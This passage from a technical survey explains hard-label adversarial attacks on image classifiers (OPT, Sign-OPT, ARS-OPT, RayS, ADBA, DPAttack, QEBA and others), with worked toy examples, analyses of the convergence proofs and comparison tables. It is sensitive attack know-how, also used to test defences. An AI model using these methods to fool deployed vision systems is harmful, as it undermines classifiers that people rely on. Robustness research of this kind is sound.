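where n⊥ is the part of n perpendicular to θ, and n·θ is the cosine of the angle between the two. At (1, 0) the normal is (0.6, 0.8), so the gradient is −3.33 × (0, 0.8) / 0.6 = (0, −4.44). Turning upwards therefore shortens the distance. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, prove a similar relation between the gradient of g and the gradient of the margin. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* puts OPT and its successors in a separate class from attacks that estimate the normal. The formula suggests that the two classes are close relatives, since the gradient of g is the sideways part of the normal, reversed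 and rescaled.

### Where the distance jumps or becomes infinite

The formula fails where the ray is tangent to the boundary, because n·θ is then zero. In the earlier example, the label is blue only where b exceeds a²/2 + 2. The ray along b = 2a touches this parabola at (2, 4), 4.47 away from the original. Slightly steeper rays enter the blue region at about that distance, and flatter ones never enter it, so g jumps from 4.47 to infinity.

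g can also jump between two finite values. Suppose the toy classifier had an extra blue disc of radius 0.2 around (0, 1). A ray that just clips the disc's right edge succeeds at a distance of 0.98. A ray that just misses it continues to the straight boundary, at 2.21.

Cheng and colleagues describe g as "usually continuous" and support this with plots for three two-dimensional classifiers, including a small neural network and a decision-tree model. The plots are illustrations and don't prove anything about large image networks.

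Infinite values of g are a bigger practical problem than jumps. If no direction near θ succeeds at any distance, the attacker learns nothing from small turns. This is common in targeted attacks, so the attacker starts with the direction towards an image of the target class, where g is finite. Yuan and colleagues treat finding such a direction and improving it as separate bottlenecks. Cheng and colleagues also bound g for images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

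### How OPT measures a slope

The attacker has to run a whole search to find one value of g. For the first direction, OPT uses the search described earlier, which moves outward in equal steps until the label changes and then repeatedly halves the last interval. In the toy example with steps of 0.5 along (1, 0), the label first changes on the seventh query, at 3.5. Another 13 queries narrow the interval to less than 0.0001, for a total of 20.

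Later searches can start by testing the new direction at the previous distance. If the test succeeds, the attacker shortens the distance by 1% at a time until it fails. If the test fails, the attacker lengthens the distance by 1% at a time until it succeeds. A binary search between the last two distances then refines the result.

OPT uses these values to estimate the gradient by finite differences. It draws a random vector u and computes

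[(g(θ + hu) − g(θ)) / h] · u,

with h = 0.005. In the toy example, take θ = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The distance is 3.3333 along (1, 0) and 3.3113 along (1, 0.005). Their difference divided by 0.005 is −4.41, close to the true slope of −4.44. Moving θ against this slope turns it upwards. The attacker tries several step sizes and measures g for each. A step size of 0.3 leads to (1, 1.32), where the distance is almost exactly 2.

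The distances must be precise because dividing by h magnifies any error 200 times. If each distance could be up to 0.01 too long, the estimated slope could be anywhere from −6.4 to −2.4. Finding the distance along (1, 0.005) to within 0.0001 takes 11 queries, two to bracket the boundary and nine to halve the interval repeatedly.

OPT averages the estimates from 20 random vectors, because a single estimate is very noisy when there are many coordinates. At 11 queries per vector, each gradient takes 220 queries, so 10,000 queries allow at most 45 gradients, even without counting those used to search for a step size. The averaged estimate is still inaccurate. On a 224 × 224 colour image, its cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.01, even if the slope along every random direction is exact.

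Cheng and colleagues claim that OPT needs a quarter to a third as many queries as the Boundary Attack to find changes of similar or smaller size. Their results on MNIST come close to this. In untargeted attacks, OPT's average ℓ2 change was 1.05 after 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was 1.11 after 143,000. OPT's advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where its average after about 125,000 queries was 4.71, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did slightly better after about 141,000 queries, with an average of 0.221 compared with OPT's 0.237.

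Cheng and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for OPT, which they describe as the first to guarantee a rate for a label-only attack. If the gradient of g changes at a limited rate and the attacker computes g accurately enough, the average squared length of the gradient falls below τ² within a number of iterations proportional to d/τ². As with HopSkipJump's theorem, the result may be only a local minimum. The condition on the gradient also means that the theorem doesn't apply if g has jumps.

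### One query per direction

The first of the 11 queries already shows whether the new direction is better. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, keep that query and drop the other ten. To compare θ with a nearby direction θ + hu, the attacker queries the new direction at the current distance g(θ):

sign(g(θ + hu) − g(θ)) = −1 if the query succeeds, and +1 if it fails.

In the toy example, the distance along (1, 0) is 3.33. The point at the same distance along (1, 0.1) is (3.32, 0.33), where the hidden sum is 11.3 and the label is blue, so the boundary must be closer in this direction and g has fallen. At the same distance along (1, −0.1), the sum is 8.6 and the label is red, so g has risen. The attacker sees only the labels, and can infer from them whether g rose or fell but not by how much.

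A success shows that the new direction has a successful point no further away than g(θ). A failure is slightly weaker evidence, since a ray can enter a narrow successful region and leave it before reaching that distance. The test can also give the wrong result if h is too small for the precision of the binary search. For example, the search in the first section stopped at 3.340, just beyond the boundary, and at that distance the direction (1, −0.001) still gives blue, although it is slightly worse than (1, 0).

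Sign-OPT repeats the following steps:

1. Draw q random vectors u and test each direction θ + hu with one query.
2. Multiply each u by its sign and average the results. Call the average v.
3. Replace θ with θ − ηv, choosing the step size η by trying several values.
4. Measure the new g(θ) by binary search.

Subtracting v moves θ towards the vectors that shortened the distance and away from those that lengthened it. For untargeted attacks, the first θ is the best of 100 random directions. Cheng and colleagues set q to 200 after trying several values on a few examples. Using fewer directions made the estimates noisier and progress slower, while using more made each estimate take too long. The choice of q did not affect the size of the final change.

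The test resembles the sideways step of the Boundary Attack, which also keeps the distance from the original constant, but Sign-OPT uses failures as well as successes to choose its next direction.

### How much the signs save

Ma and colleagues write that Sign-OPT's use of signs significantly reduces the accuracy of the gradient. Their own theorem suggests that the loss is modest for a given number of directions. For a version of Sign-OPT that makes the random directions perpendicular to each other, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is close to

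√(2q / (πd)),

where d is the number of coordinates. Exact slopes along the same directions would give about √(q/d), so the signs preserve 80% of the accuracy. The cosine is low mainly because q is so much smaller than d. With 200 directions on a 224 × 224 colour image, it is about 0.03, the same as for 200 HopSkipJump probes.

Using only the signs of the slopes saves far more in queries than it loses in accuracy. Exact slopes along 127 directions would be as accurate as signs along 200, but at 11 queries per slope they would take about 1,400 queries instead of 200.

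This rough estimate agrees with the five- to tenfold saving that Cheng and colleagues report. The table gives the average ℓ2 change in their untargeted tests on 100 images from each dataset.

| Images | Queries | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 83.85 | 23.19 |
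| ImageNet | 30,000 | 16.77 | 2.99 |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 4.27 | 1.21 |

On ImageNet, Sign-OPT's average change after 30,000 queries is about 2 levels per pixel value. OPT's is still nearly 3 levels after 160,000, so OPT would need more than five times as many queries to match Sign-OPT.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the one-query test itself. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues adapted ZO-SignSGD, an attack designed for models that return scores, to minimise g. It needed far fewer queries with the one-query test than when it measured g by binary search. In another, they tried a more elaborate way of combining the signs, SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector consistent with all 200 answers. It performed about as well as the simple average.

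Sign-OPT was slightly slower than HopSkipJump at first but sometimes reached a smaller final change to the image. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, a type of image network, using 1,000 ImageNet images. After 1,000 queries, the mean change was 51.1 for Sign-OPT and 37.8 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, it was 4.57 for Sign-OPT and 5.64 for HopSkipJump.

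The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT is weaker than these results. It assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient has a limited length and that the errors in the estimates are symmetric with a single peak. After T iterations, the expected length of the gradient is then of the order

√(d/T) + d/√q.

The last line of the proof gives the first term as d/T instead, but the second term is the same. More iterations reduce only the first term, and the second shrinks only if q, the number of directions per iteration, increases. For a 224 × 224 colour image, q would have to exceed d², about 23 billion, to bring the second term below 1. With 200 directions, the theorem therefore guarantees practically nothing. The bound appears to be very loose, since varying q did not affect the final change in the experiments.

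### Looking ahead with momentum

OPT and Sign-OPT both use each gradient estimate once and then discard it. Xu and colleagues instead carry information from one iteration to the next. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard optimisation method that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position. ARS-OPT keeps a second vector m, the momentum, which starts out equal to θ and accumulates the later estimates. Each iteration has four steps:

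1. Mix the current direction with the momentum to get a look-ahead direction, θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Test q perpendicular random directions around θ′ with one query each, and combine the signs into a vector v of length 1. Then use binary search to measure the slope s of g along v.
3. Form two gradient estimates, e₁ = s·v and e₂ = k·s·v, where k = d / (1 + 2(q − 1)/π).
4. Set θ to θ′ − e₁/L and m to m − (ζ/α)e₂. Here L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of g changes, and ζ is a constant that depends on L, q and d.

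In the toy example, if θ is (1, 0.4), m is (1, 0.8) and α is 0.5, the look-ahead direction is (1, 0.6). The slope in the upward direction is −0.65 there and −1.23 at (1, 0.4), so the attacker sees that the distance is starting to level off.

The two estimates point the same way but differ in length. Because v captures only a small part of the true gradient, e₁ is far too short on average, which makes it a small step for θ. The factor k in e₂ corrects this, so e₂ averages to the true gradient over all random choices, as the convergence proof requires. With 200 directions on a 224 × 224 colour image, k is about 1,180. A single e₂ is then typically 34 times as long as the true gradient and points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. The momentum becomes useful only as these errors average out over many iterations.

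### What the faster rate assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the current distance and the shortest one is of order 1/T² after T iterations. They give a rate of (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Ignoring constants, these are 0.0001 and 0.046 after 100 iterations. The proof applies to an idealised algorithm and a smooth, convex g, where convex means that g at the midpoint between any two vectors is at most the average of its values at those vectors.

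Even the toy classifier does not satisfy this condition. The distance is 2 along (0.6, 0.8) and 3.33 along (5, 0), but at their midpoint, (2.8, 0.4), it is 2.83, which is more than the average of 2.67. The same problem arises for other classifiers because g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length. Over any range of directions where such a function is finite, it can be convex only if it is constant. Close to a minimum, g can still behave like a convex function if the length of θ stays roughly fixed, so the theorem may describe the last stage of an attack. For a neural network, it does not show that the attack finds the shortest direction, avoids local minima or copes with jumps in g.

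The constants also matter. With 200 directions per iteration on a 224 × 224 colour image, the bound guarantees that the gap has halved only after about 2,400 iterations, or more than 470,000 queries. Xu and colleagues stop their tests at 20,000 queries. The practical algorithm also replaces exact slopes with finite differences and shortens unusually long estimates, and the attacker has to guess L.

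The evidence for ARS-OPT is therefore experimental. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the changes to 1,000 ImageNet images when the attacks use no surrogate models or reduced search space. Swin is another vision transformer.

| Model and goal | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | – |
| Inception-v4, untargeted | ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | – |
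| Inception-v4, targeted | Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | ARS-OPT | 65.53 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| Swin, untargeted | Sign-OPT | 53.40 | 9.90 | – |
| Swin, untargeted | ARS-OPT | 41.91 | 7.21 | – |
| Swin, targeted | Sign-OPT | 44.91 | 25.27 | 19.95 |
| Swin, targeted | ARS-OPT | 38.85 | 12.99 | 6.96 |

ARS-OPT does best in the targeted attacks on Swin, where its final change is about a third as long as Sign-OPT's. Xu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead reduces the risk of the search getting stuck in a local minimum. The Swin results fit this explanation. Between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, the mean length of Sign-OPT's change fell by 9%, while that of ARS-OPT's fell by 24%. ARS-OPT also did better in untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. After 10,000 queries, it kept the average change below about 8 levels per pixel value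 for 30.7% of images, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT.

Momentum did not help in every test. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT, which add gradients from surrogate models to the same search, changed the images much less in that test.

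## Sign-flipping searches when every pixel has the same limit

OPT and Sign-OPT search over continuous directions. An ℓ∞ limit permits a coarser search because each pixel value may change by the full amount, however much the others change. The attacker can change every value by the same amount and choose only whether each goes up or down.

### Why the search can stay at the corners

An ℓ∞ limit of ε keeps the attacker's input inside a cube around the original. If the margin is linear, changing coordinate i by cᵢ adds wᵢcᵢ to the margin, where wᵢ is that coordinate's weight. The total added is largest when every cᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which puts the new input at a corner of the cube. The best direction is therefore the sign of the gradient, a vector of +1s and −1s. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack, computes this vector and takes one step along it.

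The toy classifier has four corner directions. Along (−1, 1), each unit of size adds −3 + 4 = 1 to the sum, so the attacker needs a size of 10 to reach the boundary. Flipping the first sign gives (1, 1), which adds 7 per unit and cuts the required size to 1.43. The other two directions lower the sum and never reach the blue region. A 224 × 224 colour image has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ corner directions, too many for the attacker to try them all.

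For a curved boundary, the best change need not be at a corner. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) relies on earlier experiments in which PGD, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the limit, mostly produced changes at corners. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) says earlier work proved that the best change is always at a corner. But a small successful region can break this rule. With the extra blue disc of radius 0.2 around (0, 1), the attacker can succeed with a change of size just over 0.8 by raising b alone. All four corner directions miss the disc, so a corner search finds no successful change smaller than 1.43.

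Corner searches also produce large ℓ2 changes, because they change every pixel value by the full limit. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the ℓ2 size of the change to a 224 × 224 colour image is about 19, or slightly less if some pixel values reach the end of their range.

### RayS: one query to reject a flip

RayS, the attack by Chen and Gu, works as follows:

1. Start with the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which raises every pixel value equally.
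2. Flip all the signs in one block of the direction.
3. Query the new direction at the smallest size that has worked so far. If the attack fails there, undo the flip.
4. If it succeeds, use binary search to find the new, smaller size, and keep the flip.
5. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and repeat.

Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier has reached (−1, 1) with a size of 10. Flipping the first sign gives (10, 10), which is blue, so the attacker runs a binary search and finds a size of 1.43. Flipping the second sign then gives (1.43, −1.43), which is red. The attacker rejects this flip after one query, without measuring how bad it is. Sign-OPT uses the same test but combines the answers into a gradient estimate, while RayS acts on each answer immediately.

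Flipping whole blocks saves queries because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction, and a rough pattern of signs is often enough to change the predicted class. The search doubles the number of blocks at each stage, so trying every block once in the stages from 1 to 128 blocks takes at least 255 queries. An attack that succeeds on a 224 × 224 colour image within 296 queries, the median for one network, has therefore flipped no block smaller than 588 values.

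With unlimited queries, RayS eventually flips the signs of single coordinates and stops when no single flip makes the perturbation smaller. If the boundary is flat and the search has found a direction that changes the predicted class, the stopping point is the best corner. On a curved boundary it may be only a local minimum.

Chen and Gu tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per model, with at most 10,000 queries each. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

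| Attack | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.031 | ResNet-50, limit 0.05 | Inception-v3, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20.9% (2,617) | 31.0% (1,531) | 14.2% (656) | 21.9% (1,674) |
| Sign-OPT | 62.8% (3,188) | 60.1% (1,649) | 36.0% (2,434) | 39.9% (1,625) |
| HopSkipJump | 91.2% (154) | 99.7% (714) | 19.9% (183) | 23.7% (362) |
| RayS | 100% (47) | 99.8% (344) | 99.8% (296) | 98.9% (370) |

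OPT and Sign-OPT minimise ℓ2 size, so they are at a disadvantage here. HopSkipJump's low success rates on ImageNet are hard to reconcile with the median ℓ∞ change of 0.017 that Chen and colleagues measured after 5,000 queries, well within the limit of 0.05. The CIFAR-10 results are probably a better guide to the advantage of RayS. HopSkipJump and RayS both almost always succeed on that dataset, and RayS needs about half as many queries.

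### Exposing models that only appear robust

Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack can make this figure too high. If a label-only attack fools the model more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed changes that cause misclassification.

Chen and Gu ran RayS with up to 40,000 queries per image on five defended CIFAR-10 models, all trained on some form of adversarial example. The table compares the models' robust accuracy under RayS, PGD, and a version of PGD that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss. Both PGD attacks used 100 steps.

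| Defence | PGD | PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

The last three defences look better than the first two under PGD but worse under RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that PGD's loss is a poor guide to the boundary. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it can be the same for an image with one strong rival class and an image whose remaining probability is spread over many classes, although the first may be much closer to the boundary. RayS uses no loss and compares distances to the boundary directly.

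RayS supplements white-box attacks but can't replace them. On the first two models, it overestimated robust accuracy by 2 to 3.4 percentage points compared with the stronger white-box attack.

### ADBA: comparing two flips without measuring either

RayS runs a full binary search after every successful flip, which takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001. ADBA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests the two resulting directions at the same size, starting with the current one. If both fail at the current size, the attacker keeps the old direction. If both succeed, the attacker lowers the size and tests again, raising it if both then fail. When only one succeeds, it becomes the new direction, and the size at which it succeeded becomes the new current size.

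The best shared size gives each direction a 50% chance of success. If the two boundary distances are independent, there is then a 50% chance that exactly one direction succeeds, so a comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries. Wang and colleagues found this size by fitting a curve to measured boundary distances. For the first adjustment, it is about 73% of the current size, whereas plain halving would try 50%. In their tests, ADBA-md, the version that uses the curve, took 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain halving.

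ADBA saves queries but records sizes less precisely. Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier is at (−1, 1) with a current size of 12. At that size, (1, 1) succeeds and (−1, −1) fails, so ADBA adopts (1, 1) after two queries but still records a size of 12 instead of 1.43. In the next comparison, (−1, 1) succeeds at 12 and (1, −1) fails, so ADBA returns to (−1, 1), the worse direction. Wang and colleagues decided against comparing each winner with the old direction because doing so doubled the number of queries in preliminary tests for little improvement.

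With a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of 1,000 images for each of six ImageNet networks. Its median query count was 51% to 62% lower than RayS's. On a ResNet-50, the medians were 273 for ADBA-md and 721 for RayS. The RayS median is more than twice what Chen and Gu measured, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used newer network weights.

### DPAttack: a better start and flips that follow it

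RayS and ADBA both start from all ones, whatever the image. DPAttack, the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, derives its starting direction from the image without any queries. It divides the image into small square blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to express each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns. For each pattern, it measures how much the strength varies across the blocks and draws random noise with the same variance. It then transforms the noise back into pixels and uses the signs of the result as the starting direction.

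On a ResNet-50, this direction reaches the boundary at a median ℓ∞ size of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for RayS's start. The paper's explanation is that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most within natural images. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation is 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on the ResNet-50. Simple stripes of alternating sign do almost as well, with a median of 0.072, so much of the benefit may come from using large patches of a single sign.

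DPAttack's second change is to keep each run of equal signs in the starting direction together and flip groups of these runs, rather than halving blocks at fixed positions. Fixed halving can group signs that need flipping with signs that are already right. In the toy example, flipping only the first sign of (−1, 1) is a great improvement, but flipping both gives (1, −1), which never succeeds. Keeping runs together reduces the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image to between about 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the transform's blocks.

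The two changes depend on each other. On the vision transformer, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of images within 500 queries with neither change or with either one alone, and on 85.5% with both. On an adversarially trained network, the new start with fixed blocks reduced the success rate from 45.0% to 28.5%. Adding the pattern-following flips raised it to 47.0%. The full attack, which also tries a start based on coloured squares, reached 50.5%.

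### How sign flips approximate the gradient

The same paper analyses why searches like RayS work. It begins with an attacker who picks corners at random and hopes that one points roughly along the gradient. To find a corner with a cosine of at least ζ with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to try

m ≥ ln(1/δ) · e^(Cdζ²)

corners, where d is the number of coordinates and C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with C = 1, a cosine of 0.1 and a probability of 50%, this is about 1.5 × 10¹³ samples. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, evidently a misprint.)

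This number is sufficient but not necessary. The inequality behind the proof implies a minimum of about 3 million samples, which is already far too many for one image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the minimum exceeds 10³²⁶. Blind search is therefore infeasible, and RayS avoids it by keeping every flip that helps.

A second theorem covers the version of RayS with shrinking blocks. If ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss and d* is the final direction, then

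sign(∇L) · d* ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) · (1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of signs that match the gradient minus the number that don't. On the right, ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, G is an upper limit on the largest of them, and ϖ is the total relative error from choosing blocks that are not the best. If the choices are nearly perfect and all coordinates matter about equally, almost every sign matches and the search approaches FGSM. The theorem assumes that the boundary is locally flat and the errors are small, and it gives no guarantee once ϖ reaches 1. An attack can succeed long before all the signs match. In earlier experiments with a score-based attack, getting the signs right for the top 20% to 30% of gradient coordinates was enough for success rates above 70%.

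The paper also proves that pattern-following flips beat fixed blocks, assuming the gradient's signs are the same over connected patches. Its measurements fit this assumption poorly, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Among the largest 2% of gradient values, same-sign patches average only about one value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers.

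### Results for DPAttack

The table gives untargeted success rates on 200 images per model, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for ResNet-50 and CLIP. CLIP is a large version of the image–caption model, tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its block size during the attack, which takes about 15 queries on standard models and 25 on robust ones.

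| Model | Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| CLIP | 50 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| CLIP | 1,000 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| CLIP | 15,000 | 91.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 1,000 | 44.5% | 45.0% | 48.5% |

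DPAttack's advantage is largest when the attacker has very few queries, and it nearly disappears when the attacker has many. With 5,000 queries, all three attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, but the median number of queries was 263 for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. On the adversarially trained models, DPAttack's lead over ADBA is two images on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet, too few to show a clear difference.

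### Targeted attacks need a direction first

DPAttack's start contains no information about any class, and its tests are all untargeted. RayS's start also lacks this information, so GuidedRay, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, uses its first queries to look for a direction that reaches the target class, then runs RayS for the rest of the search.

The attack distorts an image of the target class by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, then uses the signs of its difference from the original as a search direction. It tests each direction with one query, at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the distorted image. Variety among the candidates matters more than their individual quality. On CIFAR-10, 38% of the directions worked in sets of 200 similar candidates and 40% in varied sets, but only 73% of the similar sets contained at least one working direction, compared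 with 98% of the varied sets.

With a limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded in 81.0% of targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, compared with 38.9% for RayS and 51.8% for HopSkipJump. Against an adversarially trained model, its success rate fell to 5.7%, and none of the four other attacks in that test exceeded 1.3%.

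## Searching fewer dimensions and borrowing gradients from other models

Attacks that estimate a gradient can also save queries by searching fewer dimensions than the image has, as RayS does with its blocks of pixel values. The accuracy of their gradient estimates depends directly on the number of dimensions.

### How accurate an estimate from labels can be

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT both test random directions with one query each, reverse those that point the wrong way and average the results. For q directions that are perpendicular to each other, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared cosine between this average and the true gradient is

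(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1),

where d is the number of coordinates. To see why, let βᵢ be the cosine between direction i and the gradient. After the reversals every βᵢ counts as positive, and the average has a cosine of (|β₁| + … + |β_q|)/√q. Squaring the sum gives q squares, which average 1/d each, and q(q − 1) products of two different cosines, which average 2/(πd) each. Dividing by q gives the formula.

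By this formula, searching a space of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 colour image, would raise the cosine that 100 probes reach from about 0.02 to 0.08. An attacker searching all 150,528 coordinates would need about 1,600 queries to reach 0.08.

The attacker can draw the test directions from a subspace, a set of changes with only n free coordinates. The estimate then misses the part of the gradient outside the subspace. If the part inside is ρ times as long as the full gradient, the estimate's cosine similarity to the full gradient is ρ times its cosine similarity to the part inside.

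If the attacker in the toy example changes only a, the search has one dimension instead of two. The boundary normal is (0.6, 0.8), so ρ is 0.6, and the shortest successful change is 3.33 instead of 2. An attacker who always changes a and b by the same amount also searches one dimension, but ρ is then 0.99 and the shortest successful change is 2.02. For any flat boundary, restricting changes to a subspace makes the shortest successful change 1/ρ times as long.

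Searching a random subspace gains the attacker nothing, because the subspace typically keeps only a √(n/d) share of the gradient's length. With a sixteenth of the dimensions, that share is 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.08 is 0.02 again. To do better, the attacker needs a subspace that keeps a larger share.

### Smooth, low-frequency and learned subspaces

*QEBA* keeps the steps of HopSkipJump but draws the probes from one of three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions:

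- The spatial version draws random noise on a 56 × 56 grid and enlarges it to 224 × 224 by interpolation, so neighbouring pixels change together.
- The low-frequency version uses the discrete cosine transform and keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction.
- The learned version computes gradients for 280,000 images, averaged over five reference models that the attacker can inspect. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these gradients vary most.

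In the experiments, a subspace of this size kept about half of the gradient's length. By the formula, an estimate from 100 probes then has a cosine of about 0.04 with the full gradient, twice that of an estimate from 100 probes in the full space. An attacker without the subspace would need four times as many probes to match it. The paper gives this cosine as 0.06, which is more than its theorem allows.

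The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet images. An attack succeeds if the average change is below about 8 levels per pixel value, or about 2.5 levels under the stricter limit.

| Limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | Spatial | Low-frequency | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 8 levels | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
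| 8 levels | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 2.5 levels | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5 levels | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces clearly help, but the test is too small to rank them because each pair of images accounts for two percentage points. The learned subspace takes by far the most preparation but has no visible advantage. According to the paper, the reason may be that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

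Low-frequency noise helps less on smaller images. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) tests random changes to the search direction and accepts one only if it shortens the distance by a set minimum factor. With 1,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and otherwise identical settings, the average ℓ2 change was 0.79 with either ordinary or low-frequency noise. For the main tests, Rossi kept the lowest 10% of frequencies on ImageNet but the lowest 90% on that CIFAR-10 model.

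### Bayesian optimisation with fewer than 1,000 queries

An attacker with only a few hundred queries can make very few gradient estimates, even in 9,408 dimensions. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems with few dimensions and a limited number of queries. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the answers so far. For every untried point, this model predicts a value and estimates its uncertainty. The attacker queries the point with the highest expected improvement over the best value so far, updates the model and repeats.

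Bayesian optimisation becomes much slower and less effective as the number of dimensions grows, so Shukla and colleagues search a small subspace. In one ImageNet example, the subspace has 972 dimensions, an 18 × 18 grid for each colour channel. For ℓ2 attacks, the 972 numbers set the strengths of low-frequency waves. For ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker copies each number in a coarse grid across a block of pixels. The attacker fixes the limit on the perturbation's size beforehand and stops at the first success.

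The method maximises a value that is 0 if the attack succeeds and −1 if it fails, so every value used to fit the Gaussian process is −1 until the search ends. The expected improvement is then highest far from earlier failures, so the method mainly spreads its queries out. Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier has an ℓ2 limit of 2.4, and moving by 2.4 in either direction along either axis fails. The largest gaps are then in the diagonal directions, and one diagonal move, (1.70, 1.70), succeeds. Spreading out works in two dimensions but can't cover 972 dimensions, so much of the method's success probably comes from the choice of low-frequency or blockwise changes.

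Shukla and colleagues claim that, with budgets of up to 1,000 queries, their Bayesian search succeeds 2 to 10 times as often as earlier attacks and uses a tenth to a twentieth as many queries. Such budgets suit their method because the Boundary Attack and its successors have barely begun to shrink their initial perturbation after 1,000 queries. But if the Bayesian search fails, the attacker has no successful input.

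### Testing a surrogate's gradient on the target

A surrogate model can supply a direction far better than a random one, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand how well the surrogate fits the target. The Biased Boundary Attack mixes the surrogate's gradient into its noise at a preset strength. SQBA, by Park, Miller and McLaughlin, combines a surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's estimates. Ma and colleagues object that both attacks set the surrogate's weight by trial and error, which works badly when the surrogate's gradient is far from the true one.

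Ma and colleagues' own attacks treat the surrogate's gradient as one more direction to test on the target. Both build on Sign-OPT's search for the direction θ with the smallest boundary distance g(θ). The attacker first runs a binary search along θ on the surrogate, which requires no queries to the target, and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the boundary. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance. The attacker then draws random directions and makes them perpendicular to the surrogate's gradient and to each other.

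Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler attack, tests each direction with one query, gives it a plus or minus sign based on the result, and adds up the signed directions. The target's label can therefore reverse a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way. If a surrogate for the toy classifier had weights 3 and −4, following its gradient at (1, 0) would mean turning down. The query along (1, −0.1) returns red, so the attacker turns up instead. But the surrogate's gradient has only as much weight as each random direction. With 200 directions, even a perfect surrogate gives a cosine of only 1/√200, or about 0.07, because the other 199 directions are random.

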